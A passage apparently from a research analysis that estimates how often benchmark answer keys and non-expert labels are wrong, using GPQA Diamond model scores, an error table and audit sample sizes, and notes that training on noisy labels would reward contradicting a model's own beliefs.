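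The model's accuracy should be measured on the same questions, but developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond. Diamond was selected for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong, so non-expert labels would score lower on it than on the full set, and models would probably score higher. The best model in Vals AI's ranking of September 2026 matched the answer key on 189 of the 198 Diamond questions. Its accuracy on the full set would be about 80% if it matched the key on only two thirds of the other 250 questions, and about 95% if it did as well on those as on Diamond.

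This range is an assumption, so the second estimate is less reliable than one based on human and model scores from the same questions. At 80% accuracy, correcting for guessing and using the lowest error rate above gives a lower bound of 56% on d. At 95% accuracy, if the model does as well on the questions that non-experts got wrong as on the rest, d is also about 95%.

| Labels | e | d | D |
|---|---|---|---|
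| Curated key for exam-style questions | 2% (1% to 4%) | 70% (50% to 90%) | 1.4% (0.5% to 3.6%) |
| One non-expert's labels on graduate-level questions | 66% (61% to 71%) | 80% (56% to 95%) | 53% (34% to 67%) |

On these figures, training a model on the non-expert labels would reward it for contradicting its own beliefs on about half of the questions. This assumes that one person labels each question and nobody checks the labels later.

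A small review would considerably improve the estimate for the non-expert labels. By checking 100 randomly chosen labels, an auditor could measure D to within about 10 percentage points. Improving the estimate for the curated key would take much more work. Even if D were known to be 1.4% and experts found no errors in 300 accepted labels, nearly 1% of the accepted labels could still be wrong, and d could be anywhere from about 60% to 100%.
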